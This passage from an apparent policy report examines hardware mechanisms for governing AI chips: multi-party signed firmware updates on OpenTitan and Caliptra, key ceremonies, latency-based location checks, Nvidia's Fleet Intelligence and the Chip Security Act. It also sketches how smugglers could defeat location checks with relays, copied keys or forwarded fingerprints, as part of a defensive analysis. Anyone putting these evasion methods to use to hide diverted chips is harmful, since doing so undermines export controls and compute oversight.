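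Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) describes OpenTitan as the first commercially available open-source chip of its type to support secure boot with SLH-DSA. The current chip keeps its root public keys in memory that can be written only once, and each key can be for either ECDSA or SLH-DSA, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. The chip also distinguishes between test, development and production keys. A finished device won't start firmware signed with a test key, which would have prevented the mistake Binarly found in 2024. Google announced before the November results that it plans to add ML-DSA in the next generation.

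Caliptra, which reuses parts of OpenTitan, is closer to what an AI chip would need because chipmakers can build it into their own data-centre processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists attestation, firmware updates, rollback protection, and signing-key management and revocation among its services. Caliptra's fuses cover an elliptic-curve key together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA key, which are the kinds of key needed to combine classical and post-quantum signatures in a hybrid scheme.

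The biggest unanswered question is who would control the chip. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* defines a chip's owner as whoever may sign code for it, and allows the owner to be more than one entity. To transfer a chip, the current owner wipes its secrets from the chip and signs a request to unlock it, after which the chip can accept a new owner. A data-centre company would normally own its hardware in this sense. Under a treaty, the signatories would have to be the owner instead, because otherwise the company could unlock the chip and install whatever code it liked. The same procedure might let one group of signatories transfer control to another, but somebody would have to guard the chips while they were unlocked.

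Neither design includes the guarantee processor's rules or a way to settle disputes among governments. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a suitable processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, and suggest starting from OpenTitan or something similar. Reusing parts that others have built and examined should save much of the work on secure boot. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a laboratory study, with Google and lowRISC, that looks for weaknesses in the finished chip. This testing is as important as the open design, because a correct design doesn't guarantee that the silicon will resist a physical attack.

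### Missing signatories and running clusters

No proposal has settled what to do if a signatory stops responding. If updates require three of five signatures, losing one signatory would reduce the chance of having enough signatures from 99.9% to 98.6%. Losing a second would reduce it to 86%, and losing a third would make updates permanently impossible. The remaining signatories would therefore want to replace a missing one while they still have signatures to spare.

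One option is for the chip to require fewer signatures after a delay, for example one fewer if a party hasn't answered for 30 days. But an attacker could then bypass a signatory by keeping it offline for a month, and the chip can't distinguish a party that is absent from one that is refusing to sign. Appointing deputies with their own keys would avoid the delay, but there would be more keys to steal.

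Accusations would be hard to settle too. A signature proves that a party approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne think a party would probably need evidence from every device that holds its private key to prove that it did not approve one. A government accused of secretly signing an update for its own chips might be unable to clear itself.

Updating a cluster during a training run is another open problem, which Reuel and colleagues included in their 2025 list. If all the chips stop together, a ten-minute restart would add less than 0.01% to the 116-day run. Updating one 72-chip rack at a time would take nearly three days for 30,000 chips, and the run might stall throughout if every chip has to take part in every step. Stopping everything at once is therefore faster, but a faulty update could then disable the whole cluster. Operators would want to test the update on a few racks first, and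 the rules would have to set how long old and new versions may work together.

The restart also affects the compute log described earlier. Clearing a chip's memory sets its count to zero, so the half-trained model must be reloaded from storage with a certificate of the work already done. If the update has changed the keys that sign certificates, the new firmware needs a list of old keys to accept. If the list is too short, honest developers lose months of work, but if it includes a key from a version with a known flaw, an operator could use that flaw to forge a low count.

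### Protocols, proofs and a trial ceremony

Protocol study can deal with much of this before anyone builds a chip. Analysts can list every message a chip accepts, who can sign it, and what happens if it is late, repeated or missing. They can also compare voting rules, as in the table above, and look for ways a majority could give itself permanent control. None of this needs special equipment, and mistakes are easy to correct at this stage.

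Formal proof can go further for small pieces of code. A computer-checked proof could show that the boot program never starts firmware without enough valid signatures, whatever an attacker sends it. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on its chips' small control processors. Parts that nobody can patch later, such as the first boot program and any fallback version, would benefit most.

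The proof's value depends on the statement it proves. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about computer-checked proofs in cryptography, where experts often still have to examine the theorem's wording. Petrie and Aarne's sample code for *k*-of-*n* approval, for example, ensures that no signer's name counts twice, but not that each name has a different key. If one party had registered the same key under two names, it could supply two of the three signatures. Proving that the code counts three different names would not reveal this problem, but trying to prove that it counts three different keys would. Neither proof could show that the keys belonged to three independent parties.

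A key ceremony, a scripted event at which the parties create keys in front of witnesses, could answer that last question. In a trial, five organisations could each generate a key on equipment they chose, put the public halves into 100 OpenTitan boards, and sign an update together. They could then declare one key stolen and measure how long it took to revoke it on every board, including some whose operators had been told to resist. The trial would need no AI chips and could start with existing products.

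Repeated drills would also measure availability, which so far is only assumed to be 95%. As in the test with altered enclosures, 59 successes in a row would be enough to show a rate of at least 95%. Here, a success would be an answer to an unannounced request, and at one drill a week the test would take a little over a year. Drills can also reveal problems that a protocol analyst might not think to include. In February 2020, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, had to postpone a ceremony for the keys that secure that system because staff couldn't open a safe.

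## What earlier programmes show about study and prototyping

Whether to study a problem or build a prototype depends on what kind of answer is missing. Sometimes people still have to specify what a mechanism should do, such as whether a count of training compute includes recalculated work. Analysts and negotiators can settle that on paper, and building hardware would not settle it. Physical facts, such as how much an interlock slows a chip, usually have to be measured. Sometimes the question is what a determined attacker would find. Designers can defend against the attacks they think of, but they need skilled people to attack a working version to learn about the others.

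Many questions in this field contain all three kinds of unknown, so it helps to separate them first. One example is whether a chip can show where it is. Somebody has to specify how precise the answer must be and what happens when a chip doesn't reply. How closely anyone can locate a chip over the internet is a physical fact that has to be measured. Finding out whether a smuggler can make a chip in one country appear to be in another requires people to attempt it. Location checks are also closer to wide use than the other proposed mechanisms, so there is already a record of what study, measurement and deployment have each contributed.

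### What study settled about location checks

In the most promising kind of check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a chip in Singapore answers a nearby server in 0.8 milliseconds, it must be within 80 km of the server. A chip in southern Hainan, China, about 2,000 km from Singapore, could not answer in under 20 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is little evidence that it is far away.

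In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a feasibility study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne compared this approach with others. They found it much less precise than GPS, but harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. They concluded that adding it to chips through software alone seemed feasible and relatively cheap.

In October 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more detailed comparison, which one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers considered inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory software, and locating a chip electronically through satellites, the networks it connects to, or timed signals. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure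 and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Study can replace measurement here, because the exact cost of an inspection doesn't matter if inspections never come out ahead at any plausible cost. The result still depends on the range of scenarios. Inspections would look much better if smugglers found an inexpensive way to fool every timed check. Feldgoise recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

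Studies have been less successful at measuring how much smuggling there is. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such estimates extrapolate from the schemes investigators have found. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is. Timed checks on a random sample of exported chips could narrow that range, since someone would have to account for every chip that did not respond. Regulators might learn more from a limited trial of these checks than from better statistics on known cases.

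### What measurement added

The speed of light sets the best possible precision, but the actual precision depends on signal routes and the distance to the nearest honest server. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured the actual precision on rented GPUs with only an ordinary customer's access.

Their results varied widely. In one test, they got usable times from 30 of 48 reference points for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The best of these only narrowed the location to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and the check wrongly accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. In another test, 169 measuring devices around the world timed connections to a machine with an Nvidia B200. The nearest device gave a radius of 79 km, and together the devices placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. For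 a machine with an older V100, the best radius was 298 km. A radius of 79 km or 298 km would be enough to distinguish Singapore from southern China, but 3,168 km would not.

Analysts could have predicted that nearby servers would give tighter limits, but probably not that the best limit would be 40 times tighter than the worst. The trial also exposed two practical problems. The B200 machine did not respond to ordinary pings, so Alpay and Alpay had to time connections to an open port. One of the 169 devices reported an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its registered location was wrong. A verifier would need a way to discard such readings without giving operators an excuse to discard accurate ones.

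Timed checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET researchers cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is accurate enough for most export controls, but not for telling neighbouring data centres apart. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, which matters when a company in one country rents computing power in another.

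### What smugglers might do

The obvious way to cheat is with a relay. Suppose the owner of a smuggled chip in Hainan uses an ordinary server in Singapore to answer the signals. If every reply needs the chip's signature, the server has to forward the challenge to Hainan, and the answer arrives at least 20 milliseconds late. But if the owner can copy the chip's private key to the server, the reply will arrive on time, and the check will locate the key instead of the chip. Timing alone can't fix this, so even a simple location check depends on the tamper protection and key security discussed earlier.

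Alpay and Alpay try to avoid relying on a key. Their program measures how long different parts of a chip take to reach different areas of memory, which gives each chip a physical fingerprint. The pattern stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use, and it always distinguished two chips of different models. A verifier would often need to tell apart two chips of the same model, and for that they rely on earlier research by others.

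Alpay and Alpay argue that a relay couldn't reproduce the right fingerprint, but it might not have to. The timed signals reach the server's network connection, not the chip, and one of their full scans of a chip took about 2.5 seconds. That is long enough for a distant chip to send its fingerprint to a server that answers the timed signals. An independent attacker would probably try this early. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the operator can also simply cut the power or refuse to run the program.

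Nvidia already has monitoring software in use. In December 2025, it announced an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. The software reads telemetry from the chips and can check signed statements about their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

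On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia did not give a start date or list the chips it would cover. Voltgrid News also relays a report that the signed statements work only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would exclude the H100 and H200.

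Monitoring 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that the software works in ordinary data centres, but it shows little about whether the software would catch smugglers, because the customers chose to install it and had little reason to evade it. The requirement should reach some less willing customers, and Nvidia will start to learn how people evade the software only when that happens.

The industry's main objection mixes these issues together. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill on chip tracking and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist, later told MIT Technology Review that he remembered Nvidia's private response as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It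 Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't answer the magazine's request to confirm his account.

Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass. But Reuters reported in 2025 that independent experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available, and Nvidia has since deployed a version of it. It is therefore hard to argue that the checks are infeasible, at least on the newer chips, though it is still fair to say that their resistance to smugglers is untested.

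That test would not be expensive. A government could rent chips in two countries and pay several independent teams to make a chip in one appear to be in the other. The test would need no new chips and could run before worldwide deployment. Some opponents insist on proof at full scale before any requirement is imposed. Only a requirement can produce that proof, but the test could answer much of their concern beforehand.

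### What Congress may order

The bill is the Chip Security Act, which Foster and others introduced in May 2025. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and in July there was a move to add it to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it along with two other chip bills. A day later, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had yet to release the final text. So the Act is likely to pass, but its deadlines could still change.

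*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March version of the Act with the original. The last column below assumes the Act becomes law at the end of December 2026 with the March deadlines.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
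| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| A requirement to add the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The first requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The government would therefore deploy what exists and study improvements at the same time. That makes sense for location software, which Nvidia can update. It would be slow for anything that needs a new chip design, because chipmakers might not know what the government wanted until the end of 2030.

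None of the provisions Rehman quotes requires anyone to attack a mechanism before companies rely on it. The Commerce Department could include such attacks in its two-year assessment, or start them in the first year without waiting for the assessment.

Some problems in the bill can be found without an experiment. Rehman, who has no legal training, noticed on reading it that on-site audits only have to be "periodic". If operators know when inspectors will come, they can move chips or bring in substitutes beforehand, so at least some visits should be random or at short notice. The bill would also accept several kinds of mechanism, and Faisal mentions inventory monitoring as one of them, but CSET's comparison found inventory tools insufficiently secure. Congress or the Commerce Department could fix both problems by changing a few words.

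Third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March text seems to require more than that, with companies reporting whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. This stricter rule could produce many more reports. If 1% of 100,000 chips that had not been diverted were out of contact for longer than the repair period, it would produce 1,000 reports without any smuggling.

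Foster wants to go further and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill to do this in the new year. A faulty licence check could stop a data centre, which is more serious than wasting an investigator's time with a faulty location report. Experience with Fleet Intelligence would therefore be only limited evidence that a licence system was ready.

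### What a fuller prototype would cost

Location software could build on chips, networks and tools that already existed, but a flexHEG system would need much more new work. Petrie and Aarne divide that work into four projects and estimate how many person-years each would take.

| Project | Person-years | What the finished version depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | None of the other projects |
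| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to assess existing network controllers, and 10–40 to design a new processor block | The enclosure |
| Accurate compute graph | About 20 for a way to describe and check workloads, and about 4 for translation tools | The guarantee processor |
| Automated checks of the rules | 4 for basic checks, and 10 or more for sophisticated ones | The processor and the compute graph |

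The total is roughly 42 to 92 person-years, and it could be higher because the last figure has no upper limit. The new processor block accounts for 30 of the 50 person-years between the low and high totals, so a short study of how much of OpenTitan a team could reuse would improve the estimate more than anything else. Petrie and Aarne give no separate figure for combining the four parts.

Their overall budget is $10 million to $100 million. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, labour would cost between $12.6 million and $27.6 million. The low end of the budget would therefore not quite cover the smallest version of the plan, while the high end would leave over $70 million for manufacturing chips, test equipment and outside attackers.

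The dependencies between the projects mostly concern trust in the finished system, so much of the work can proceed in parallel. A compute graph is believable only if it comes from an unaltered processor, and the processor is trustworthy only inside a secure enclosure. Engineers can still develop the graph on an ordinary programmable network card and add security later, while mathematicians start on the automated checks using records from standard training software.

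If each project had a team of ten and the work divided neatly among them, the four projects would take 4.2 to 9.2 years in sequence, or 2.4 to 4.4 years with four teams working at once. The total labour would be the same. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting all four at a modest size and expanding whichever need it most. They expect deployment within two to four years if the system is easy to fit to existing machines. Otherwise it would have to wait for new accelerator designs.

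The three kinds of unknown are spread across all four projects. In the compute graph project, the team has to invent a language for describing workloads, which is a specification problem, and record exactly when chips run each program and change their memory, which is a measurement problem. It also has to find out whether an operator could feed the guarantee processor false memory readings, perhaps while sending honest data over the network. Petrie and Aarne ask whether each further operation could make this deception harder to maintain, so that an attacker couldn't get away with a single false entry. Analysts can design checks with that property, but someone would have to attack the checks to find out whether they work.

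### Study first, or both at once

This example uses assumed numbers to show what it costs to start building before a study is finished. The study takes 12 months and costs $2 million. The prototype takes 18 months and costs $9 million, spent at $500,000 a month. There is a 30% chance that the study will overturn the design, in which case everything built so far is useless and the builders start again.

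| Plan | Months to a finished prototype | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Study, then build | 30 | $11 million |
| Both at once, and the study supports the design | 18 | $11 million |
| Both at once, and the study overturns the design | 30 | $17 million |
| Both at once, on average | 21.6 | $12.8 million |

On average, working in parallel saves 8.4 months and costs an extra $1.8 million, or about $214,000 for each month saved. Even if the study overturns the design, the prototype is finished no later than under the cautious plan. But if the chance of the study overturning the design were 80% instead of 30%, the average saving would fall to 2.4 months and the extra cost would rise to $4.8 million, or $2 million for each month saved.

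So the decision depends mainly on how likely the study is to change what the team should build. For an enclosure that chance is probably low, because nearly every proposed rule needs one. It is higher for automated checks if negotiators haven't decided whether to limit training compute, reinforcement learning or something else. A team that writes sophisticated checks for one rule may then have to discard most of them. Basic checks, such as counting the operations behind a result, are safer to build first.

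The example probably understates the benefit of building early, because it assumes that the people doing the study learn nothing from the prototype. The 2026 measurements of GPU workloads took only days of chip time and helped later researchers ask much better questions. But a team that has worked on a design for a year may be reluctant to abandon it, even if the study's findings clearly count against it.

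AI may also be making testing scarcer than design. It can help people draft protocols, compare voting rules and look for gaps in them, but a hardware test still has to run its full length. If designs accumulate faster than anyone can test them, shared equipment and skilled attackers will be worth more than more proposals. Both take time to assemble, which is a reason to fund them before the designs are complete.

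### When prototypes mislead

A prototype can give false confidence by leaving out the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne's network-card prototype would deliberately postpone that part, the security requirements. If it ran quickly, a funder might conclude that the whole system was nearly ready, even though nobody had yet tried to make it report false information.

The remedy is to decide beforehand what each result would mean. Suppose a team builds an unprotected version of the compute log and it halves training speed. Adding protection is unlikely to make it faster, so the team has learned with little work that it needs a different method or dedicated hardware. If the unprotected version barely slows training, the team has learned only that a protected version is worth building. A simple prototype is therefore better at ruling designs out than at showing that they work.

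Trying the hardest part early also helps. Petrie and Aarne say the main uncertainty is how easily the system would fit modern hardware and leading AI workloads, yet their plan leaves full integration until after the four projects. They suggest two investigations that could reduce the risk sooner: how often accelerators need maintenance, and exactly when chips execute instructions and change their memory. A crude trial in a working data centre, with an empty enclosure and a modified network card, could inform both. It could also show whether technicians can reach the cables, before anyone finishes a secure processor.

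Another objection is that an early prototype fixes the design before anyone knows whether it is the right one. Once people have written software for it and officials have learned to use its reports, a better design has to displace it. This can happen even if no law requires the early design. If neoclouds in many countries install Fleet Intelligence and American auditors get used to its records, later location checks may have to imitate it, even if attackers find a different approach more secure.

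The risk is much smaller for a prototype that nobody depends on. Petrie and Aarne expect their plan to change as results come in, and they describe an easier fallback design that would keep the same enclosure and processor but classify workloads from whatever data was available. With enough money, they would explore the alternatives in parallel. A funder could also require each team to publish how its parts connect to the rest, so another team can replace one part without starting again. The funder could set the date of the outside attack at the start, before anyone has a product to defend.
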